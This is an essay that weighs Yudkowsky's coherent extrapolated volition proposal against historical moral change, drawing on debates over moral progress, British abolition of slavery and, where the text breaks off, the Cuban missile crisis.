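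Some people fear the result of extrapolating their neighbours, whom they regard as rotten. Yudkowsky asks what they are comparing their neighbours with. Anyone who recoils from an imagined outcome does so with his own mind, which CEV extrapolates along with the others. This is a fair reply to people who are alive when the machine runs, but it doesn't help a person of 2000 who recoils from what a machine built in 1800 might have done, because that machine would have had no information about his mind.

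People in the reading group answered Goetz's remark by saying that values can be judged by their consistency and that societies can fall short of their own values. The second answer at least lets people today find fault with the past. Gwern observes in *The Narrowing Circle* that Thomas Jefferson, who became president in 1801, surely saw that slavery was on its way out, and yet he kept slaves. We can condemn him by his own convictions, and people in 2200 may be able to condemn us in the same way.

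But falling short is a matter of conduct rather than standards. A commenter on *Value evolution* applied this distinction to the ancient Greek belief in a lost golden age. Greeks who thought their ancestors more virtuous could mean that the ancestors lived up to shared standards better, not that they had better standards. It is much harder for a society to admit that its values are worse than its ancestors' than to admit that its behavior is.

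Consistent values may not always be better, which would limit how useful consistency is as a test. In *Value evolution*, Goetz wrote that the virtues of the *Iliad* come close to reflective equilibrium, while Christian teaching about loving one's enemies made Western ethics far more contradictory. A judge who cared only about consistency would have to prefer the Homeric warriors' values. Inconsistency can show that values need repair, but a cruel code may need less repair than a kind one.

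### Progress or drift

Today's values would make a better standard if we had reason to think that values have been improving and not merely changing. One LessWrong contributor asked what evidence there is that the change has mostly been progress rather than drift. Goetz argues in *Value evolution* that there can't be any, because a society that came to believe an earlier age had better values would adopt them and then judge by them. He challenges readers to describe a world in which a whole society thinks the values of some past century were superior, and goes on thinking so for a hundred years without changing its own. If this could never happen, then nothing we might have observed would have been evidence against moral progress, so what we do observe can't be evidence for it.

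This argument would also cast doubt on progress in physics. A society that believed its ancestors' physics was better than its own would eventually go back to it, and yet we have plenty of evidence that physics has improved. An American of 1800 would recognise some of the improvement himself if he saw an aeroplane take off. In ethics, we need improvements that people of both periods would recognise. The fall in the number of children dying of disease is one. But such improvements don't show that history would do better than CEV, because people in 1800 already wanted their children to live, and a machine that extrapolated their wishes would surely have found that out. The changes that might distinguish history from CEV are the ones that the American would dispute.

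Goetz also claims that people adopt new values when doing so benefits those in power. He suggests that Christianity let rulers exploit people without keeping large armies to control them, and that it rescued the eastern Roman Empire when there was nothing left to plunder. He admits he is no expert on Rome. A commenter objected that the empire reached its greatest extent around the year 100 and that Christianity gained official toleration only in the early fourth century, which leaves two centuries that the theory does not explain. Better historical evidence for this claim would still not support his test. Values that spread because they benefited the powerful might be good or bad. Goetz writes that he does not know how to express coherently the idea that values are getting better, so he can hardly say that history did better than CEV would have done.

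Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, tries to keep the idea of moral progress without assuming that later moral views are better. He had urged readers to make ethical choices that will still look good after a great deal of moral progress. Some objected that future generations will merely have different views, and that calling today's acceptance of homosexuality progress is circular. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, he answers that he counts as progress only changes the reader considers improvements, whether because they come closer to an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. He does not think morality is objective, but he cares what he would conclude if he learned and reflected more. He compares this to taste in art, which he thinks is subjective but can still be cultivated.

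This is a reasonable way for one person to think about his own future. It is less useful for comparing two periods, since the American of 1800 could adopt Karnofsky's definition word for word and apply it to different changes. Karnofsky accepts that he has nothing to offer a reader who is unmoved by his examples. But a modern judge who asks what he would value after more reflection may decide that history since 1800 has gone wrong in ways he hasn't noticed yet. His approval of that history is therefore no longer automatic, though two centuries of accidents still affect where his reflection starts.

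Gwern thinks that history looks like progress partly because people leave out the cases that don't fit. He criticises the idea, associated with the philosopher Peter Singer, that people have steadily widened the circle of those they care about, from family to class, nation, humanity and finally animals. Gwern points out that much has also fallen out of the circle. Modern people have dropped the gods, whose wishes and possessions the ancients took care to respect, along with sacred animals and the graves of their ancestors. Societies have at various times required, forbidden and permitted infanticide or abortion. Modern people count each widening of the circle as progress, but when they narrow it, they say there was never anything real to care about.

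In an online discussion of the essay that guzey started, one commenter told a story about islanders who sacrifice to a volcano god and a sea goddess. When they discover that the volcano god is dead and that a man with drums and fireworks has been living off their offerings, they stop sacrificing to the volcano but continue sacrificing to the goddess, who is real. They care about gods as much as before and have only learned a fact. Gwern himself quotes C. S. Lewis making a similar point, that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them know more than their ancestors but are not more humane.

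Another commenter noticed that this defence also works against Singer. If the islanders' discovery did not narrow their concern, then people who begin to care about animals because they have learned how animals' brains work have not widened theirs either.

If the American of 1800 differs from us mostly because he holds false beliefs, his values were never very far from ours, and CEV would have revealed this by supplying the facts. In principle, CEV could have reproduced any change of mind that came from learning something.

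Changes in values that come from changed circumstances are harder to deal with. Gwern notes that the United States has executed nobody for treason in decades, and suspects this is because no traitor could now bring about an invasion. He expects the old attitude to return if the country faced a real threat. If people have become gentler because they are safer and richer, rather than because they know more, it is less clear whether an extrapolation starting from the poorer and more dangerous world of 1800 should include the change.

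### Does the trend point to moral truth?

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that the direction of moral change is evidence for *moral realism*, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, and that people can know some of these truths. If he is right, there is a moral standard independent of the values of both 1800 and 2000, and history has been moving toward it.

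He calls the direction liberal, meaning that people increasingly regard one another as moral equals, respect individual dignity and oppose needless violence and coercion. In Europe the murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, whereas about half are now. Slavery is illegal everywhere. In 1804 the sitting vice-president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks, which would be unthinkable for a respected politician today.

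Huemer gives three reasons for thinking these changes are not drift. They all fit one coherent outlook, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society. He names nine issues, from war and slavery to torture and women's suffrage. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of all nine moving in the liberal direction would have been (½)⁹, or 1 in 512.

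Natural selection is too slow to account for the trend. Racial segregation lost its respectability in the United States within a few decades, and nobody thinks this happened because racists had fewer children. Huemer grants that each issue might have a separate economic or political cause, but it would then be a remarkable coincidence that the causes all worked in the same direction. He prefers to explain the trend the way we explain agreement in science. Ancient peoples told different stories about the origin of the earth, while astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela now agree because they have found out something true. Huemer adds that liberal beliefs don't look like products of bias, since both evolution and culture would lead us to favour our own group.

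The figure of 1 in 512 is correct only if the nine issues were independent, which Hopster (2019) denies in *Explaining historical moral convergence*. Opposition to slavery was linked to opposition to racism, and the end of the colonial empires affected the rise of democracy. Countries also influenced one another through imitation, pressure and bargaining. If the nine issues amounted to only three independent ones, the chance of their all moving in the liberal direction would be 1 in 8, which is not remarkable.

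Hopster also thinks that societies became more alike in wealth, technology and trade, met similar problems of cooperation, and settled on similar rules to solve them. People's wish to be consistent also contributed to this convergence. A dog lover who condemns dog-fighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference between the two or change his mind about one of them. None of this requires moral truths that exist apart from human minds. Hopster adds that realists have trouble explaining periods when values got worse, because they can only say of Nazi Germany that bias clouded people's judgement.

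A steady trend need not lead towards the truth, even if Huemer is right that it isn't random. guzey asked how anyone could distinguish consistent moral progress from consistent moral regress. The society that moved from B to A could have taken centuries, changed its mind on nine related issues and persuaded its neighbours, and its philosophers would find the trend just as impressive. Huemer can reply that liberalism is plausible on its own merits, but then his argument depends largely on our finding it plausible, and the trend produced us.

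Nathan Cofnas, another philosopher, thinks two processes explain the trend without any discovery of moral truth. Many people favour liberal values because it serves their interests. People also empathise more easily as societies become richer and better at suppressing violence, but Cofnas argues that evolution gave us empathy for reasons unrelated to moral truth. He concludes that convergence on liberal values supports neither moral realism nor its denial. The economist Robin Hanson similarly thinks growing wealth explains the changes better than moral discovery does. He notes in Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress* that a theory of moral discovery has further implications worth checking.

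Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, finds a hole in the part of Cofnas's explanation about self-interest. Self-interest is a poor guide to morality if morality has nothing to do with people's interests, but some philosophers think morality consists of the terms on which self-interested people could reasonably agree to live together. If they are right, people bargaining for their own advantage might discover moral truths without looking for them.

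### What a critic of CEV would have to show

A critic of CEV might welcome Huemer's conclusion because it would supply an independent standard, but it would also help CEV. Huemer thinks that people gain moral knowledge by intuition and careful reflection, often by overcoming the biases of their own culture. If people found moral truth this way over two centuries, a machine that extrapolated their reflection should find the same truth sooner.

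If Cofnas or Hanson is right instead, history changed people's values in ways that reflection alone might never have. But then the trend gives us no reason to think the new values are better, except when judged by our own values. To show that history did better, the critic needs both a standard that history came closer to meeting and a process other than reflection by which it did so.

If societies discover moral truths by trial and error, ordinary history might find some that extrapolation would miss. A commenter in the discussion that guzey started suggested that moral truths may resemble the principles of game theory, the mathematics of how people's choices affect one another, and that economic and social change might lead societies to them. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer argues that some social mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement, given the right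 institutions. The American of 1800 might then have learned more from two centuries of trade, protest and failed experiments than from any amount of thought. CEV does model people's influence on one another, but only the kinds they would endorse, and a slaveholder might not endorse the influences that would do him the most good.

Whatever the answers to these questions, we and the American can't each use our own values to overrule the other. Yudkowsky suggests a way to find common ground by imagining unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear they may be wrong about something important. They ask what advice they would give an American atheist with the same job. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice general enough to correct mistakes that a person doesn't know he is making, and they should then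 follow it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the atheist to extrapolate his own volition and include everyone else's.

An American of 1800 and people today couldn't usefully tell each other to adopt their own laws, but each might accept advice about how to go on correcting mistakes. One such piece of advice is to build a machine that extrapolates everyone's volition. Another is to build no such machine, keep institutions open to change and let people go on arguing. The second also favours nobody's present values, and an American of 1800 might well have found it easier to accept.

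## The abolition of slavery in the British Empire

Between 1751 and 1775, British ships carried about 832,000 captives out of Africa, more than any other country's ships. The figure is an estimate from SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, which historians based on records of about 36,000 voyages. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to free the slaves in most of the empire, both without a machine to work out what the British would want if they knew more and thought faster.

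Abolition is one of the best examples a critic of CEV could give of history doing well. Our approval of it isn't just a product of the values history gave us, since the captives on slave ships didn't need those values to object to being there. But the critic must still show that CEV would have done worse. If more knowledge and reflection would have led the people of 1750 to abolition, a machine carrying out CEV could have brought it about much sooner. If abolition required something else, the machine might have missed it.

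### From the Quakers to the act of 1833

Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he knows of no organised movement to abolish slavery before the eighteenth century, although philosophers and lawyers had criticised it since antiquity and slaves had always tried to escape it. By his account, the first community to question slaveholding consistently was the Quakers, a Protestant group without priests in which any member could speak. Some Quakers in colonial America were objecting to slavery by the 1680s, though others owned and traded slaves. By the 1770s, a Quaker who kept slaves could not remain a member.

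Brown thinks it mattered that these Quakers lived in places like Pennsylvania, where slaves usually made up 5 or 10 per cent of the population. People there saw slavery up close but could question it without threatening their whole way of life. In Barbados, where the economy depended on slaves, Quaker objectors had no success.

In 1787 a small group of activists in London formed a committee against the slave trade. Brown gives the most credit to Thomas Clarkson, who first had the idea of a national campaign and worked on almost nothing else until 1807. Matthew Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that within a few years local societies all over the country were petitioning Parliament, and people of different classes and religions were refusing to buy sugar grown by slaves. Hundreds of thousands signed the petitions. Brown points out that most of them gave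 up nothing by signing, because few people in Britain owned slaves or knew anyone who did.

Parliament moved more slowly. The French Revolution produced a conservative reaction in Britain, and the campaign stalled. After William Pitt, the prime minister, died in 1806, several politicians who had long opposed the slave trade came into office together. Opposing it was one of the few things they could agree on, although slavery was not why they had come to power and they lasted only about a year.

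The slaves already in the colonies remained slaves for another quarter of a century. Slave owners had friends in the governments of the 1820s and helped write the regulations meant to restrain them. In 1832 the Reform Act gave more people the vote, again for reasons that had little to do with slavery, and the new Parliament was far more open to the abolitionists. The act of 1833 freed the slaves gradually and paid their owners £20 million, but gave the slaves no compensation. William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher, estimates that the payment to owners was about 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending.

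### Why Parliament acted

For a century British historians treated abolition as proof of their country's virtue. Eric Williams attacked this view in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped pay for the Industrial Revolution, and that Britain turned against slavery when its West Indian colonies became less profitable and its manufacturers no longer needed them. If Williams was right, slavery was already in decline and the abolitionists only made it end sooner.

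Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was thriving when Parliament attacked it. MacAskill, who accepts this, notes that the British colonies were producing more sugar than the rest of the world combined, and that the price of sugar rose by about half after slavery ended. Brown told Wiblin that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. Most specialists now reject Williams's claim about falling profits, but Wyman-McCarthy says Williams's claim about the influence of free-market ideas has lasted better. Brown thinks historians still have work to do on the connection between abolition and industry.

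Brown's own explanation is political. Late Roman lawyers had already held that slavery was contrary to nature, and Europeans had talked about natural rights for centuries without applying them to enslaved Africans. In the 1760s and 1770s American colonists began to claim natural rights against Parliament. Their British opponents called them hypocrites because they kept slaves, and the Americans answered that British ships had brought the slaves there. Neither side intended to free anybody, but their accusations led people to see slavery as somebody's fault rather than a fact of life, and opposing it became a way to show one's virtue. When Britain lost the American colonies, part of its elite began to wonder what was wrong with the empire, and the abolitionists could point to slavery.

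Other writers give more credit to the slaves. In 1791 the slaves of Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, began the revolution that created Haiti. A rebellion in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 helped convince members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies. In Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, Eric Schliesser complains that MacAskill never mentions Toussaint Louverture or Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the Haitian revolution. He thinks MacAskill credits moral change for what revolution, war and payments to slaveholders achieved. This criticism is slightly unfair, since MacAskill discusses the Jamaican rebellion and names enslaved rebels among those who ended slavery, but his heroes are mostly campaigners.

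These causes could all have operated together. Parliament outvoted the slaveholders and paid them compensation, and none of the accounts involves them changing their minds.

### How likely was abolition?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that abolition might easily not have happened. He finds no long trend towards it outside north-western Europe. In China, several rulers tried to reform or abolish slavery, but it came back when new dynasties took power and ended for good only in 1909. France abolished slavery in 1794, restored it eight years later and ended it permanently only in 1848. Even in the twentieth century, Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers.

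He also doubts that people's wish to be consistent would have ended slavery without a campaign. Societies can live with inconsistency for a very long time. In 1901 Mississippi opened a prison farm where convicts picked cotton under threat of the whip. The worst of its practices lasted until the 1970s, in a country that had banned slavery and thought of itself as free. In 1824 Fowell Buxton, who was leading the British campaign, would reportedly have been content to see slavery end within seventy years.

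The 80,000 Hours summary of Brown's interview also argues that if abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several lasting campaigns to ban slavery, but only one has ever started. This argument has some force, because if each century had offered a 10 per cent chance of such a movement, the probability of forty centuries passing without one would be less than 2 per cent. But newspapers, cheap pamphlets and a powerful Parliament may have made a movement much more likely in eighteenth-century Britain. And once the British movement had spread across the world, nobody could find out whether another would have arisen without it.

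Historians mostly agree with MacAskill that abolition was not inevitable, but some think it was more likely than he suggests. David Eltis argues that once people in north-western Europe accepted equal rights, the pressure to be consistent worked against slavery. Brown told Wiblin that the start of the movement was the really unlikely event. Abolitionists then worked in Britain for nearly fifty years, and Brown agreed that people who keep trying until politics turns in their favour do not need much luck. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown uses "contingency" to refer to the unusual circumstances after the American war, while MacAskill uses it to refer to the choices activists made.

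To use abolition against coherent extrapolated volition under Goetz's test, a critic must show that something worked fairly reliably to end slavery and that reflection could not have replaced it. Neither MacAskill's account nor Eltis's easily supports both claims. If MacAskill is right, history turned out much better than could have been expected. Someone deciding in 1750 whether to switch on a machine would have had to consider all the courses of history in which slavery lasted into the twentieth century or never ended. If Eltis is right, abolition was likely, but because people drew the consequences of their own principles, and a machine that let them think longer ought to have drawn those consequences sooner.

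### Reasoning with a slaveholder

In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson tells the story of William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister in South Carolina who owned slaves and edited a proslavery newspaper. In 1835 he read a chapter by Francis Wayland arguing that slavery violated the slaves' right to personal liberty. Brisbane was shaken and found that he could not refute Wayland without giving up his own republican principles, but he went on justifying slavery.

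Brisbane had the facts, the argument and time to think, but at first these were not enough. Anderson's explanation is that power biases moral judgement. A slaveholder can enforce his wishes, so he never has to take the slaves' claims seriously, and he can respond to a good argument by looking for a better excuse. Whole churches also looked for better excuses. In *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (2015), the historian Alec Ryrie describes how some Protestants defended slavery ever more idealistically while others attacked it ever more forcefully. Slaveholders who had called slavery a necessary evil could come to call it a good.

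In an address to American philosophers, Anderson (2015) concluded that bias of this kind calls for stronger methods than argument. Many people, including those the rules oppress, have to resist the rules in practice. The powerful won't really listen as long as they can routinely get their way. They have to reason with the people beneath them only when organised contention takes that ability away.

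Contention also produces knowledge. After slavery ended, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to try out some form of free labour without knowing in advance what it should look like. According to Anderson, the freed people's disputes over its terms were critical in shaping how societies understood freedom. She calls such attempts "experiments in living" and thinks they are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

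Anderson's account also helps with the problem of judging history by values we inherited from it. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she asks how we can know that abolition was moral learning without assuming that our present beliefs are right. She looks at how people changed their minds. If they did so after losing a known source of bias, we have some reason to trust the change, whether or not we like the result.

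Abolition is the best case for the history test. CEV gives a slaveholder more knowledge and time to think, but he remains a slaveholder. If his power corrupts his judgement, a wiser version of him may only be better at defending himself, and extrapolation lacks the means of correcting him that existed in history.

However, the British case does not fit Anderson's account perfectly. The people who signed petitions in the 1790s had never had any power over slaves to lose, and pamphlets, sermons and pictures were enough to persuade most of them. This suggests that argument works well on people with nothing at stake but badly on people with a great deal at stake. Even Brisbane eventually changed his mind, freed his slaves, left for the North and became an abolitionist.

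Contention does not always help the right side either. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a comment on one of Anderson's essays, points out that social movements can be reactionary and can fail. The West Indian slaveholders were organised too, and Brown thinks they were exceptionally good at it. Animals and small children cannot organise at all, yet most countries have laws against cruelty to them.

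Brown has a different view of what argument failed to do. He told Wiblin that he walks past homeless people sleeping on warm grates in New York, thinks it shouldn't be this way, and then remembers he is late for work. He also eats a lot of meat, though he believes he can't really defend it. He suspects many people in the eighteenth century felt the same about slavery. They could see it was wrong without being told or having great moral insight, but it seemed to be how the world worked, and they always had something else to do.

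If Brown is right, abolition is a much worse example for the critic. CEV acts on what people would want, whether or not they would ever act on it themselves. The disapproval of a man who does nothing about slavery therefore counts as much as Clarkson's. Britain's long delay would then have been a delay in acting, and a machine could have acted for people in 1750. Anderson's argument is strongest when applied to slaveholders, whose judgement was at fault, while Brown's applies to the much larger number of people who weren't slaveholders.

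### A change of mind or a change of people

Perhaps neither argument nor contention changes many adult minds. Public opinion can change completely without anyone changing their mind, because the old die and the young grow up with different views. In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, dropped the question. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the law's supporters were persuaded or were replaced by younger people who opposed it.

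Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to distinguish the two possibilities. They used panels from the survey between 2006 and 2014, which put the same questions to the same people several times, and they examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. They compared two models of how a person answers. In the "active updating" model, each answer is the previous answer plus a change:

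*yₜ* = *yₜ₋₁* + *vₜ*.

In the "settled dispositions" model, each answer is a fixed personal baseline, *U*, plus a temporary disturbance:

*yₜ* = *U* + *vₜ*.

Suppose a woman gives a 3 on some scale, and then a moving film leads her to give a 5 at the next interview. If she is actively updating, 5 is her new starting point and her third answer should be close to it. If her disposition is settled, the effect of the film wears off and she should drift back towards 3. Researchers can see which happens more often by asking enough people the same question three times.

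Kiley and Vaisey found little evidence that large numbers of adults had changed their views or habits for good, though the results varied from question to question. Most of the apparent change was temporary or measurement error. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people, and more common in public behaviour, such as going to church or joining a party, than in private attitudes.

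This might be a serious problem for a CEV seeded in 1750, because it would extrapolate the people alive then, and the men who voted for emancipation in 1833 had not been born. If Britain changed because planters and their friends died and people with other views replaced them, then giving the planters of 1750 another fifty years to think might not have changed their opinions.

But the survey shows only how little people change in ordinary life. The respondents did not learn every relevant fact, think for years without distraction or find out what it is like to be someone else, and the survey followed each of them for only about four years. It is therefore weak evidence about how idealised reflection would change them, just as four years of a person's ordinary life would be weak evidence about how much mathematics he could learn by studying full time.

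Later work also found more change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six much longer panel studies, because lasting changes often follow events such as leaving home or having children, and a short study captures few such events. It found strong support for the view that adults change persistently, though the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

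The British timetable suggests that both processes mattered. The campaign grew from a small committee to a national movement in about five years, far too fast for one generation to replace another. Emancipation came 46 years after the committee first met, by which time most of the adults of 1787 were dead.

The definition of CEV has people "grow up" farther together, so perhaps the extrapolation could include new generations. The machine might predict what a planter would think if he had spent his childhood somewhere else. But if early experience settles most opinions for life, whoever chooses the childhood more or less chooses the opinions. A child would probably oppose slavery if he grew up among Philadelphia Quakers and probably wouldn't if he grew up on a plantation, whichever family he was born to.

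### Everyone alive in 1750

Parliament gave most of its attention to the planters. CEV would have given them much less, because it would also have counted the slaves in the colonies, the captives at sea and all the West Africans whom raiders might seize next year, none of whom could vote for a member of Parliament. Anderson thinks contention is necessary, but it was partly a way for slaves to make people who could otherwise ignore them take notice. A CEV machine would have to count them from the start.

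The slaves' wishes would also weigh heavily, because CEV favours strong, clear wishes, and few wishes are stronger or clearer than a slave's wish to be free. Brisbane's wish to keep his slaves contradicted his own republican principles. A machine that could examine his mind would have detected this without waiting until he was ready to listen, just as it detects that Fred's reasons for killing Steve are a rationalisation.

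Still, a slave who wants to be free does not necessarily want to abolish slavery. Brown tells of West African princes, slave traders who were themselves captured and shipped to the Americas. After returning home by way of England, they resumed slave trading. They knew at first hand what slavery was like, and apparently still thought it acceptable for other people. For most of history, Brown says, people who opposed slavery opposed only the enslavement of their own kind. Perhaps the princes would have changed their minds after more reflection, but their case makes it harder to argue that the "knew more" condition would be enough by itself to turn people against slavery.

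Slaveholders would have objected strongly, and strong disagreement can prevent coherence. Parliament needed only a majority, so in this respect abolishing slavery may have been easier for Parliament than it would have been for CEV. Yudkowsky's rule that stopping something should take less agreement than bringing it about does not settle the matter. A slave would have seen the machine as stopping a kidnapping, while his owner, as Brown remarks, saw emancipation as confiscation and would have wanted the machine to stop that.

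Much would then depend on the rest of humanity, who neither owned slaves nor were slaves. In Britain, such people turned against slavery quickly once they heard about it. If the British public of 1790 was typical of uninvolved people who learn the facts, CEV might have found wide agreement against slavery in 1750. But many people in 1750 lived in societies that kept slaves, while the British found slavery easy to oppose because it happened across an ocean.

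The defender of CEV can also appeal to the phrase "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky included it partly so that the extrapolation would cover "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", meaning the ways ideas and company make people kinder. On this reading, the extrapolation could include whatever brought about abolition: the pamphlets, the boycotts, the freed people's arguments about wages, and perhaps the fear of another Haiti.

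The last of these, the Jamaican rebellion, shows the difficulty, because it contributed to niceness in the end but did so by frightening people. If the machine includes only the influences that people would welcome, the planters' extrapolation will leave out the rebellion. If it includes whatever makes people nicer, it needs a definition of "nicer" beforehand, which the extrapolation was supposed to provide. Yudkowsky would presumably let people's own wishes about extrapolation decide, but the slaves would have had such wishes too, and he doesn't explain how to combine theirs with the planters'.

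The experiments in living raise a more practical doubt about extrapolation. Abolitionists predicted that free workers would produce more than slaves, and slaveholders predicted that without slavery little would get done on the plantations. Brown thinks the slaveholders were largely right. A very capable machine might have predicted this, and perhaps even how freed people would bargain over their hours and wages. But it would have had to predict how people would behave in a situation none of them had ever been in, whereas ordinary history didn't depend on such a prediction because people actually lived through the change.

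If the machine had found too much disagreement, it should have left slavery alone, and history would have gone on roughly as before. This makes failure less harmful than it looks. But the machine could have done serious harm by acting only where people agreed. People in 1750 surely agreed that they did not want to die of smallpox or old age. If the machine had granted that wish and left slavery to politics, the planters of 1750 might still have been running their plantations in 1850, and abolition would have lost whatever help it got from the passing of generations.

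### What the delay cost

The discussion so far has covered whether CEV would have reached the values that Britain reached in 1833, but people also had to live through the years before that. According to SlaveVoyages, ships of all countries took about 7.58 million captives from Africa from 1751 to 1850, three-fifths of everyone the Atlantic trade carried off in more than 350 years.

Eltis's *The Volume and Structure of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* gives older estimates for the British trade of 1,637,300 departures from Africa and 1,364,800 arrivals between 1714 and 1779, which means about one person in six died during the crossing. For 1780 to 1807, the estimated death rate was about one in fifteen. These figures leave out everyone who died before boarding a ship and everyone born into slavery in the Americas.

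The slave trade continued after British abolition, and ships of other countries carried almost two million more enslaved people after 1825. SlaveVoyages dates the end of slavery in Cuba to 1886 and in Brazil to 1888. Parliament could make laws only for British subjects, so Britain had to bribe or threaten other countries or intercept their ships. A machine as powerful as the one Yudkowsky has in mind could have stopped every ship at once.

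Suppose a machine built in 1750 had ended the Atlantic trade immediately but left the world with slightly worse values than history did, so that 1,000 more people became slaves in every later year. That is a little over 1 per cent of the yearly trade in the late eighteenth century. If we simply count people, it would take about 7,600 years for these additional slaves to equal the number enslaved during history's extra century of trade. If the difference were 10,000 people a year, it would take about 760 years. In general, if *L* people become slaves because of history's delay, and *d* more become slaves each year because of the machine's worse values, the two totals are equal after *L*/*d* years.

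So a critic who judges only the endpoint can correctly say that CEV did worse in both cases, even though millions of people would have had good reason to prefer the machine. The critic can answer that humanity may last far longer than 7,600 years, and that over a long enough future any permanent loss outweighs any delay. That is true, but it applies only if the loss is permanent, and Yudkowsky's machine is supposed to leave people free to change their minds and even to replace it. If people had corrected the remaining fault within a few centuries, as they corrected many others, ordinary history would never have made up for its delay.

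Even if the machine had only a one in three chance of stopping the trade in 1750, and otherwise left history unchanged, it would have spared about two and a half million people on average by 1850. A critic could overturn this result by showing that the machine might have prolonged slavery. Under Yudkowsky's rules, it is hard to see how the machine could have done so on purpose, because every slave would have objected. It is easier to imagine the machine prolonging slavery by accident, by keeping the slaveholders alive.

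## The Cuban missile crisis and the luck in realised history

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If they had, the America of 2000 that Yudkowsky imagined showing to people from 1800 might never have existed. A critic who compares CEV only with realised history ignores that possibility. How much weight it deserves depends on how likely war was and how likely a CEV machine would have been to cause a disaster of its own.

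### Saturday, 27 October

In 1962 the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000. The historian Barton Bernstein estimates in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* that their first salvoes would have had 50,000 to 100,000 times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb.

When President John Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviets were putting missiles in Cuba, he and most of his advisers favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. Kennedy managed to keep the crisis secret for a week, and during that week he changed his mind. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade instead.

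On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack the missile site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy now held back. About an hour before, another U-2 pilot, Chuck Maultsby, had got lost over the Arctic and flown into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to escort him home. The engineer Martin Hellman recounts in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the decision to fire those missiles was effectively up to the individual pilots. Maultsby left Soviet airspace before the two sides met.

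The Americans also did not know that the Soviets had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, the local commander could have launched them without further codes from Moscow. On 28 October, the American military chiefs were still recommending an invasion. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later said that the Soviet forces would almost surely have used nuclear weapons against the invading troops.

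Kennedy ended the crisis with a secret deal. On 27 October, through his brother Robert, he agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to withdraw his from Cuba. The deal stayed secret for about 25 years, while Kennedy's former aides wrote books presenting the crisis as a triumph of toughness and planning. Readers who relied on those books would have thought that leaders had much safer control of events than they did.

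### What happened on submarine B-59

The best-known near miss of that day took place on B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying one nuclear torpedo. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear weapons, two of the three senior officers voted to fire and the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. The title of National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) sums up the popular view of him.

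Much of this story comes from Vadim Orlov, who headed the submarine's radio intercept unit. By his account, American ships were dropping practice depth charges to make the submarine surface. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, took them for real ones, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Another officer then talked him down, and the submarine surfaced.

In Arkhipov's own account, the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. He gave the account at a Moscow conference in 1997, and the National Security Archive (2022), an American group that publishes declassified documents, released it in English. American planes flew 20 or 30 metres above the conning tower, fired their guns and blinded Savitsky with searchlights. Arkhipov said that the captain could have ordered an emergency dive without thinking, and that once they were under water everyone would have assumed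 they were at war. But within a couple of minutes it became clear that the planes were firing past the submarine. Arkhipov did not say that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, and he left out his own part.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky did call for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but could not get down the narrow stairway because a signalling officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

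Ketov was not on board, and neither Orlov nor the two other crew members who confirm the order witnessed the exchange on the tower. The online encyclopaedia article *Soviet submarine B-59* reports that some other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Arkhipov probably calmed a frightened captain, but the vote is much more doubtful, and a badly placed signalling officer may deserve some of the credit. One torpedo would not necessarily have led to full nuclear war.

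### From one in 100 to even

Hellman collects assessments of the risk from people involved in the crisis. Kennedy put the chance of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said they had not thought there was any real risk of one. McNamara remembered thinking that he might not live out the week.

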